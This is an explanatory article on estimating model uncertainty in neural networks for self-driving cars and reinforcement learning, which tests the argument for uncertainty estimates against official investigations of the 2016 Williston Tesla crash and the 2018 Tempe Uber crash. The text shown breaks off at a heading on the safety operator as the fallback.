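# Model uncertainty as a safety requirement for self-driving cars and reinforcement learning

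## What a neural network reports when it does not recognise something

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a large collection of examples. Self-driving cars use such networks to find vehicles, people and lane markings in camera images, and some robots use them to choose their movements. No collection of examples covers everything a car or robot will meet. When an input is unlike the training examples (an out-of-distribution input), the network still produces an answer, in the same format as its other answers. Epistemic uncertainty, also called model uncertainty, comes from what a network has not learned. Since 2016 researchers have argued that networks on which lives depend should output an estimate of this uncertainty with each answer, so that the vehicle or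 robot can slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

Kendall and Gal (2017) opened *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with a fatal crash in May 2016 in which, according to them, a perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They wrote that a system able to assign high uncertainty to that mistake might have avoided the disaster. For that to happen, the network's uncertainty estimate has to rise on unfamiliar input, the rest of the vehicle has to act on it, and the action has to make people safer. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a car that brakes for every odd shadow creates new dangers.

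### Softmax and the closed list

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one score per class, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the sum of them all:

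p(class k) = exp(score k) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score K)]

Suppose the list is "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the scores for an image are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Because of this division, the three probabilities always add up to 100%, so even if the image shows a mattress lying in the road, no probability is left for "none of these".

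Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, not their overall level, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 93.6%. A network can therefore give every class a very low score and still output a probability that suggests near certainty. Adding an "other" class helps only partly, because the next strange object may resemble none of that class's training examples.

Users tend to read the softmax output as the network's confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) calls this reading erroneous and uses a two-class problem to explain why. All the training data lie in a middle band, where they constrain the score function. Outside the band, the function continues in the same direction. At a point far from the data, the score is so large that softmax converts it into a probability of 1, although there were no training examples there. Many other functions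 fit the same training data but give quite different scores at that point. Passing the whole spread of functions through softmax, instead of just one, yields a much less certain answer.

The effect is easy to produce with a real network. In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) converted a photograph to greyscale and gave it to Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that outlines and labels objects. The network labelled plates of food as persons, with confidences of 77% and 81%. This is a single illustration and doesn't give an error rate. Valdenegro-Toro also tabulated a selection of real-world vision applications, and only one, a breast-cancer detector, used a method that could estimate uncertainty. It ran three networks together to improve its performance, but did not use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

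### Three situations on the road

When a self-driving car encounters an object, its neural network may recognise it correctly, misclassify it with high confidence, or fail to recognise it but indicate this in its output. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that classifies a pedestrian as a static object. If the network reports high confidence, the mistake can lead to a collision, whereas low confidence can trigger a fallback, the cautious behaviour a system switches to when it cannot trust its normal output.

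Henne and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute for cognitive systems in Munich, measure this by setting a confidence threshold and calling an answer "certain" above it and "uncertain" below it. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the network is certain and wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is certain and right. Uncertain answers send the system into fallback, and those that were correct are false alarms. A network that always reported low confidence would have a remaining error rate of zero, but the car would never drive. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a suitable threshold lowered the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, and a better uncertainty estimate prevents more errors for each false alarm.

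### Noise in the observation, gaps in the learning

A network can be unsure for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation, such as a dirty lens, fog, or a distant shape a few pixels high. More training images of the same sort do not remove it, because the information is missing from the picture. Epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge") comes from what the network has not learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a sharp image of a mattress in bright sunshine may still resemble nothing in the training set. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the popularity of the two terms in machine learning to work that Gal, Kendall and others published in 2016 and 2017 (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024).

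Engineers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting and labelling more examples. To reduce the aleatoric uncertainty caused by fog, they need another source of information, such as radar returns added to the camera image. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty, so the usual label "irreducible" is a little too strong.

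Aleatoric uncertainty is the easier of the two to obtain. For a network that predicts a number, such as the distance to each point in a scene, Kendall and Gal add a second output for the expected size of the error, expressed as a variance. The training formula divides each squared error by this variance, so a large variance reduces the penalty for a mistake, but it also adds a penalty that grows with the variance. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance only where errors are large, without anyone having to label images as "uncertain". But because the network learns the second output from the training data too, that output is as much an extrapolation as the first on an unfamiliar object. Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data.

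### Three ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

All three common methods rest on the idea that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. The data determine the answer for a new input when those settings agree on it, but not when they disagree.

**Bayesian neural networks** apply the idea directly. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over its weights. The designer begins with a prior, for instance a bell curve around zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data:

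p(weights | data) = p(data | weights) × p(weights) / p(data)

The result, the posterior, gives more probability to weight settings that explain the examples well. To classify a new image, the method averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The denominator requires a sum over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights, which nobody can calculate for a network of useful size. Practitioners therefore choose a simpler family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the true posterior. According to Gal and Ghahramani, the versions of this approach available when they wrote doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train.

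Gal and Ghahramani's alternative, **Monte Carlo dropout**, needs less computation. Dropout was already a common training technique. It switches off a random selection of the network's units for each example, which discourages the network from memorising its data. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani kept it on. The same image goes through the network many times, each time with a different selection of units off. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction, and their spread serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani proved that this procedure approximates a Bayesian model, so the spread has a mathematical interpretation. The method also works on any network trained with dropout, with no change to the network.

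Their demonstration used a network trained on handwritten digits and twelve images of a "1", each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes on an image in the middle of the series, the probability for "5" ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A single pass could have returned "5" with great confidence, and only the variation between passes revealed the mistake. The method can fail, however. When Henne and colleagues applied it to a larger network (VGG16), the passes were almost identical on all three of their image sets, even after they added more dropout layers. They suspected that the large network had learned so many redundant routes to the same output that switching some off made no difference.

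**Ensembles** estimate uncertainty without Bayes' rule. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks separately on the same task, five by default. Every member sees the full training set, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The older practice of giving each member a different random sample of the data made results worse, apparently because each member then had fewer distinct examples. To classify an image, the method averages the members' probabilities, and disagreement among members indicates epistemic uncertainty.

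Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by showing letters to networks that had learned only digits. No answer could be right, so a good method should spread its probability widely. The ensemble's averaged output became much less certain as they added networks, while Monte Carlo dropout stayed highly confident on some of the letters. In the benchmark by Henne and colleagues, ensembles also performed best on all three image sets, including one of German traffic signs. Five networks gave good results and seven gave slightly better ones, while Monte Carlo dropout needed 10 to 20 passes. However, a car's computer must store every network in the ensemble and run them all on each camera frame.

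### Splitting the total

Both dropout and ensembles yield a set of probability lists for one input. A standard calculation divides the uncertainty in that set into the two kinds. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a list of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, write the split as

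total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the predictions from separate weight settings. It represents aleatoric uncertainty because it measures the uncertainty within each setting's prediction. Mutual information measures how much the prediction depends on the weight setting, so it represents epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives mutual information as the total entropy minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

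Consider four networks that each give a probability that the road ahead holds an obstacle, with "clear road" as the only other class.

| Probability of "obstacle" from each member | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.90, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
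| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When all four members output 0.5, they agree that the image is ambiguous, as it could be in thick fog. Total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. When two members output 0.99 and two output 0.01, the average is again 0.5 and total entropy is again 1 bit, so the averaged prediction is the same as in fog. But each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the members, which the training data did not resolve. When three members output 0.01 and one outputs 0.90, the average gives "clear road" a probability of 77%. A car that acted on the likelier class would drive on, but the mutual information of 0.60 bits would be a reason to slow down.

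If all four members give "clear road" 99% when there is an obstacle, mutual information is 0, so no threshold on disagreement can catch the error. A threshold on total entropy would have to be below 0.08 bits to catch it, and would then also flag every clear scene that the members rate at 99%. Such agreement is quite possible among networks that share a design and a training set. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their digit networks on letters, the networks agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1.

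When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, variance replaces entropy. The variance among the members' average predictions is the epistemic part, and the average of the variances they predict is the aleatoric part. If one member predicts 2 degrees left and another 2 degrees right, each with a variance of 1, the epistemic part is 4, the aleatoric part is 1 and the total is 5. Using the average alone can be dangerous, because in this case it would steer the car straight ahead, which neither member predicted.

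The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is itself disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data could reduce, contradicts the usual measure, mutual information. All the training examples come from one place, where each label is a coin flip. In a second place, a single hidden coin toss fixes the label for every example. The mutual information about the label there is 1 bit, all of which counts as epistemic. More data from the first place never reduces it, but one example from the second place removes it completely. More data therefore helps only if it is the right kind, and another million kilometres on the same roads may add nothing about an object that never appears on them.

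Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of this problem. During training, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as all the members converged on the same hedged answer, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The problem is artificial, and the proof behind this collapse assumes training that drives every member to the same best prediction, which an ordinary ensemble trained once on one dataset need not reach. For such ensembles, Young derives a different flaw in a simplified linear model, where the size of the disagreement depends on how widely the designer scattered the starting weights. It seems safest to treat high mutual information as a warning, and low mutual information as only weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

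### Calibration

A neural network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To check this, testers sort the network's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Valdenegro-Toro describes the usual summary, the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a network gives 800 of 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, while it gives the other 200 with 60% confidence and 60% of them are right. The gaps are 5 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 percentage points.

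Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A network that answered "clear road, 99%" to every image, on roads that are clear 99% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but would never detect an obstacle. Calibration is also an average over the test images, so a good score on ordinary traffic does not show that the network is well calibrated on inputs missing from the test set. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be useful for those missing inputs.

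### From perception to the brakes

Many self-driving systems divide the work into stages. Perception takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and produces a list of objects with their classes, positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, partly from its class, since a pedestrian and a parked car move differently. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, which a control stage turns into steering, throttle and braking. If perception passes on only the most likely class, the planner treats an object classified as a pedestrian with 51% probability exactly like one classified with 99%. Henne and colleagues describe a design in which each perception stage reports its uncertainty to a supervising system, which decides at run time which information to use and can switch to a separately verified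 fallback. They add that the reported uncertainty must itself be reliable enough. Some designs replace the whole chain with one network that turns camera images into steering commands, which leaves no intermediate list of objects for a supervisor to inspect.

### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, on the consequences of its own actions instead of on labelled examples. At each moment the agent is in a state, such as its position and speed and those of the cars around it. It takes an action, such as braking or changing lane, and receives a reward, a number that is high for progress and strongly negative for a collision. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. Many agents also learn to estimate the total future reward that an action in a given state will bring, often called a Q-value, and their policy is to take the action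 with the highest estimate. A neural network usually computes these estimates, and it still outputs them in a state unlike any in training, just as a classifier still outputs a class for an unfamiliar input.

Gal and Ghahramani also tested dropout on a simulated agent that moved around a two-dimensional world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. Before each move, the agent ran its network once with random dropout and took the action with the highest estimated value. Where the value estimates were still uncertain, the highest-rated action varied between passes, so the agent tried more actions. It reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. An agent driving a real vehicle has to respond to uncertainty with caution instead of exploration, at least when exploring could cause a collision.

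## The 2016 Tesla crash in Florida and the argument built on it

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph (119 km/h) in a 65 mph zone. An oncoming truck towing a refrigerated semitrailer turned left across the car's side of the road. The car struck the trailer, passed underneath it and lost its roof. The car's driver, who was alone, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

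Two US agencies investigated the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, examined whether the Tesla had a defect and published its report, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, in January 2017. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but does not make rules. It published *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* in September 2017.

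### What the investigators found

The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance features, which held the speed he had chosen, slowed the car behind slower traffic, and kept it in its lane. Engineers class such a system as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. The car also had automatic emergency braking, which worked whether or not Autopilot was on.

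The driver's last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. After that, neither he nor the car braked or swerved. The weather was clear and the road dry. The NTSB calculated from the road's profile that the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet (345 m) away, which gave them up to 10.4 seconds to react. NHTSA concluded from its reconstruction that the Tesla driver had at least seven seconds.

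The car's data contained no sign that its sensors had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", so the system gave no warning and did not brake.

NHTSA explained that automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software chose its targets using a large collection of images of vehicles seen from behind, because it was meant to prevent rear-end collisions. The side of a trailer was not a valid target in that collection. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla, but the truck was crossing its path. The system allowed one exception for unfamiliar objects, which was that with cruise control on, the car could brake for something the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, as long as the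 radar detected it too. The data showed no such detection.

None of the dozen other manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016 either. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed their path or turned left in front of them. A research project that reported in 2011 had tried such crossing tests and found that braking systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all. Its engineers also worried that making the systems respond to crossing traffic would cause more unnecessary braking. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla and closed the investigation, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

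### The argument in premises

Kendall and Gal's version of the crash, in which the perception system confused the trailer with bright sky, also appears in work by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). They add that the mistake passed from perception to the part of the car that planned its motion, and so caused the death. Neither paper sets out its reasoning in numbered steps, but the argument needs three premises:

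1. The car's perception system took the white side of the trailer for bright sky.
2. If the network had estimated its uncertainty, it would have reported a high value for this mistake.
3. With that warning, the car could have made a better decision and would probably have avoided the crash.

The conclusion is that networks in vehicles should report their epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal worded the third premise cautiously, writing that the system "may have been able to make better decisions and likely avoid disaster". McAllister and colleagues went further and called it a crucial safety requirement to understand when a component faces an unfamiliar context.

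### Did the car mistake the trailer for sky?

Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB found that the car mistook the trailer for the sky. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites NHTSA's investigation for the crash, but NHTSA does not mention the sky. Investigators could not have checked what the camera captured, because the images they recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

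The explanation may still be partly right. A white trailer can have very little contrast against a bright sky in a camera image, which might be why the data contain no record of even an unclassified object. Glare is unlikely to have been the cause, because the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck said glare was not a problem. Poor contrast is still possible.

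However, a network can mistake a trailer for sky only if it has a class for sky. Some networks, including those Kendall and Gal worked with, assign a class to every pixel of an image, but NHTSA described a system that searched for targets. Such a system can miss a trailer without giving it a wrong label. If it doesn't match the trailer to any target, it leaves the trailer off its list of objects, and the planner treats the road as clear.

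The official findings support only a weaker first premise, that the perception system failed to report a truck in plain view. The argument can still proceed from this premise, but the next premise becomes harder to defend.

### Would the network have been uncertain?

If a network has learned what vehicles look like only from behind, the side of a trailer is an out-of-distribution input, and its epistemic uncertainty should rise. Kendall and Gal believe that large image collections remove most epistemic uncertainty in computer vision. The collection used to train the Tesla's camera system was also large, but it showed vehicles from only one point of view, so its size would have helped little with a truck seen from the side.

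If the camera missed the truck because the white trailer had too little contrast against the bright sky, then much of the uncertainty was aleatoric. McAllister and colleagues illustrate this kind of uncertainty with an over-exposed image and a featureless wall, and a plain white trailer in front of a bright sky resembles both. In that case, the car would have needed another sensor that could detect the trailer, such as a radar designed for crossing traffic. The crash that Kendall and Gal used to introduce the subject may therefore be a poor example of epistemic uncertainty, at least on their own account of what happened.

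The network also might not have been uncertain at all. A patch of white paint may look just like the patches of sky in the training images, and the networks in an ensemble could then all give the same wrong answer, as the digit networks did for the letter "I".

A target-based system can attach an uncertainty to each object on its list, but it also cannot represent uncertainty about an object it failed to list. A network that classifies every pixel avoids this problem because it covers the whole image and can estimate an uncertainty for each pixel. The second premise therefore depends on the type of network as well as on the method of estimating uncertainty. No image of the truck survives, so nobody can settle whether the premise holds by running a newer network on the original camera images.

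### Could the car have acted on a warning?

Even if the camera had reported high uncertainty about the area ahead, Tesla's car had no rule for responding to it. The car braked only when the camera and radar agreed, so uncertainty from the camera would have counted as a reason not to brake. This was deliberate. NHTSA noted that manufacturers designed these systems to avoid braking for objects that were not there.

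There was probably enough time for a different design to work. The Tesla's cruise control could brake at up to half the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a car travelling at 74 mph needs about 366 feet (112 m) to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 3.4 seconds. The truck was in view for at least twice as long, although it was not across the car's lane for all of that time. A planner that slowed down early for an unclear scene could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But it would also have slowed down for other unclear scenes, and the crash reports contain no information on how often those occur.

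The car could instead have alerted the driver. McAllister and colleagues suggest an alarm that sounds when the vehicle cannot determine what to do and requires the passenger to take control. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to take over when the system cannot cope. On this trip the car had chimed six times to prompt the driver to hold the steering wheel, and each time he responded before a second, louder chime. According to NHTSA, the second chime would have come ten seconds after the first, which is about as long as the truck was in view. He might have reacted faster to a more urgent alarm, but he would still have had to look up, understand the danger and brake.

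Stopping can be dangerous too. If a driver ignored repeated requests to hold the wheel, Autopilot would stop the car in its lane. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB board member Christopher Hart pointed out that a car stopped in a lane on a fast road makes serious collisions much more likely. He compared this with aviation, where pilots remain on board because nobody has found what he called a "graceful exit" for situations that the automation's designers did not foresee. A car that detects its own uncertainty also needs such an exit, and the argument based on the Williston crash does not include one.

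The third premise was therefore false for the car that crashed. It could be true for a car with a planner that responds to uncertainty, a rule for handling conflicting sensor readings, and a safe way to slow down. An uncertainty estimate would be one part of that redesign.

### The driver and the limits on use

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

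The data showed that Autopilot required little of the driver. It was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. Once, it went almost six minutes without detecting them. The car relied on small forces on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure of attention because a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. NHTSA had been more lenient, finding that Tesla had considered distracted drivers during development and appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk.

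The NTSB also objected to where Autopilot could operate. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps and none crosses. US-27A had junctions and private driveways. The car used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road, and classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, on which it allowed speeds up to 90 mph. Nothing prevented the driver from switching Autopilot on there. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

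This remedy does not require the network to estimate its uncertainty. Tesla's engineers knew before the crash that the system could not handle crossing traffic, and the car could use a map to detect that it was on a road with junctions. A fixed rule that switched Autopilot off on such roads would have addressed the problem directly. The NTSB also favoured radio links that let vehicles share their position and speed. If both vehicles have the equipment, these links would help even when a camera fails to recognise a truck.

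The Williston crash is therefore a weak case for requiring uncertainty estimates. These estimates are most valuable for dangers that designers have not foreseen, such as a mattress on a motorway, where a map-based rule would leave the system switched on. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a better test of what a vehicle does with something it cannot identify, because the sensors did detect the person in the road.

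After the crash, Tesla changed Autopilot to warn drivers sooner and to lock out those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. But drivers could still switch it on wherever the lane markings were clear enough. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, in which a Tesla Model 3 struck a semitrailer that was crossing a highway. The driver died, and the car's data showed that Autopilot was engaged. The 2016 crash also involved a crossing trailer, but this one happened at 6:17 a.m., before sunrise, so a bright sky cannot explain it.

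### Passing uncertainty from one stage to the next

McAllister and colleagues' second step is to argue that each stage of the driving system should pass its estimated uncertainty to the next stage, which should be able to take it as an input.

They illustrate this with a self-driving car that approaches a junction as another car comes towards it. The other driver intends to turn across the self-driving car's path, much as the truck did at Williston. The perception stage detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. In a conventional system, the prediction stage receives only these wrong answers and predicts that the car will continue straight on. In the system that McAllister and colleagues propose, the perception stage may make the same mistakes, but it passes on probabilities. The prediction stage then calculates how likely the oncoming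 car is to block the road, and the planner can slow down.

The calculation adds up the possibilities, each weighted by its probability:

p(turn) = p(turn | indicator on) × p(indicator on) + p(turn | indicator off) × p(indicator off)

In an invented example, perception gives a 70% probability that a car's indicator is off and 30% that it is on. A car with its indicator on turns 90% of the time, and one with it off turns 0.1% of the time. A system that keeps only the likelier answer, "off", predicts a turn with a probability of 0.1%. A system that keeps both gets 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.7, or about 27%. If the planner treats a collision as 500 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, it should slow down whenever the probability of a turn exceeds 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Only the second system slows down, although both received the same image and rated "off" as likelier.

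In this hypothetical example, the perception system has already detected the oncoming car and is uncertain only about its indicator and lane. In the Williston crash, the Tesla had not detected the truck. The same approach could have worked there only if the perception system had passed on a probability that an undetected object was blocking the road.

McAllister and colleagues want every stage to use Bayesian deep learning, so that engineers can train the whole chain together and combine the uncertainties consistently. They are sceptical of ensembles because the uncertainties from separate ensembles do not necessarily combine meaningfully. But ensembles produced the best estimates in Henne and colleagues' benchmark of single networks, which makes the choice difficult. McAllister and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often build the stages separately because separate stages are easier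 to test. Robotics researchers had long built components that output probabilities, but had done much less work on components that accept them as inputs.

The proposal includes several caveats. One is that existing approximations to Bayesian networks can understate the variance because they assume too much independence. Suppose the training data determine only the sum of two weights, so that one can be high if the other is low. An approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot represent this trade-off and tends to keep both close to their central values, so the range of plausible answers looks narrower than it is. In the junction example, if the perception system put the chance that the indicator was on at 0.1% instead of 30%, the probability of a turn would be 0.19%, just below the planner's threshold, and the car would drive on.

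The model may also be misspecified, meaning that its designers gave a high prior probability to wrong models and a low one to the right ones. Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the possibilities the designers included. If they assumed that every vehicle ahead travels in the same direction as the car, averaging over weights cannot make the model consider a truck crossing the road. McAllister and colleagues add that errors from such approximations can accumulate along the chain, and that it is hard to tell whether a better uncertainty estimate or a better model would improve performance more. At Williston, a better model would have meant a camera network trained to recognize the sides of trailers and a radar system designed to detect crossing traffic.

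Later researchers have tested the proposal in simulation. *Capture Uncertainties in Deep Neural Networks for Safe Operation of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021), for example, tests a planner called PU-RRT in CARLA, a driving simulator. Such tests can show whether a planner makes good use of the uncertainty estimates it receives, but not whether a camera network on a real highway would have been uncertain about the trailer.

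## The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona: an unknown object treated as harmless

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing from the car's left to its right, away from any marked crossing, on a dry road with street lights. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

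In Tempe, the Uber car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact, whereas the Tesla's data at Williston contained no sign of the truck. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs those 5.6 seconds from the Uber car's data.

### From detection to impact

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history (its previous positions). The label supplied a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane.

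| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
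| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time its label for her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed, so the software usually predicted she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to track her movement, it predicted she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before the crash, none of its predictions put her in the car's path, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

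The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the software treated such an object as stationary and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her.

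This car met part of the requirement drawn from the Williston crash, because its software had a label for things it did not recognise and applied that label to the woman several times. It failed because the software responded to an "unknown" object in the same way as to one that was parked and out of the way.

The changes of label were also a warning that no single label was reliable, but the software had no rule for responding to such changes. Varying answers from repeated passes in Monte Carlo dropout give the same kind of warning. The published data contain only the winning label at each moment, so they do not show how likely the software rated the alternatives, or whether the changes came from noisy readings or from gaps in the software's training.

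People crossing away from marked crossings were a foreseeable danger. Uber trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a marked crossing. Even if it had labelled her correctly, it could have predicted her path only from her observed speed, and only if the label had stayed the same. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

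### Braking held back

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required harder or more rapidly increasing braking, it classed the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

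After the delay, the car would brake at full force only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the delay began 1.2 seconds before the crash and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The alert sounded, the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

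There had been enough room to stop earlier. The following arithmetic is the author's, based on the NTSB's figures. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20.0 m/s. Under its own limits, a full stop breaks down as follows:

- Reaching full braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, in which the car covers 20.0 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 ≈ 25.7 m.
- Its speed is then 20.0 − 5 × 1.4² / 2 = 15.1 m/s.
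- Stopping from that speed takes another 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 m.

The total stopping distance is about 42 m, and the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact. It could have started braking 1.6 seconds later and still stopped in time. If it had started to slow 3.9 seconds before impact, braking at about 3 m/s², less than half its limit, would have been enough.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian. Braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the braking force would have built up slowly. The one-second delay made the outcome worse, but the software's last chance to stop the car in time had passed more than a second before the delay began.

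Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided hitting her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph.

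### The operator as the fallback

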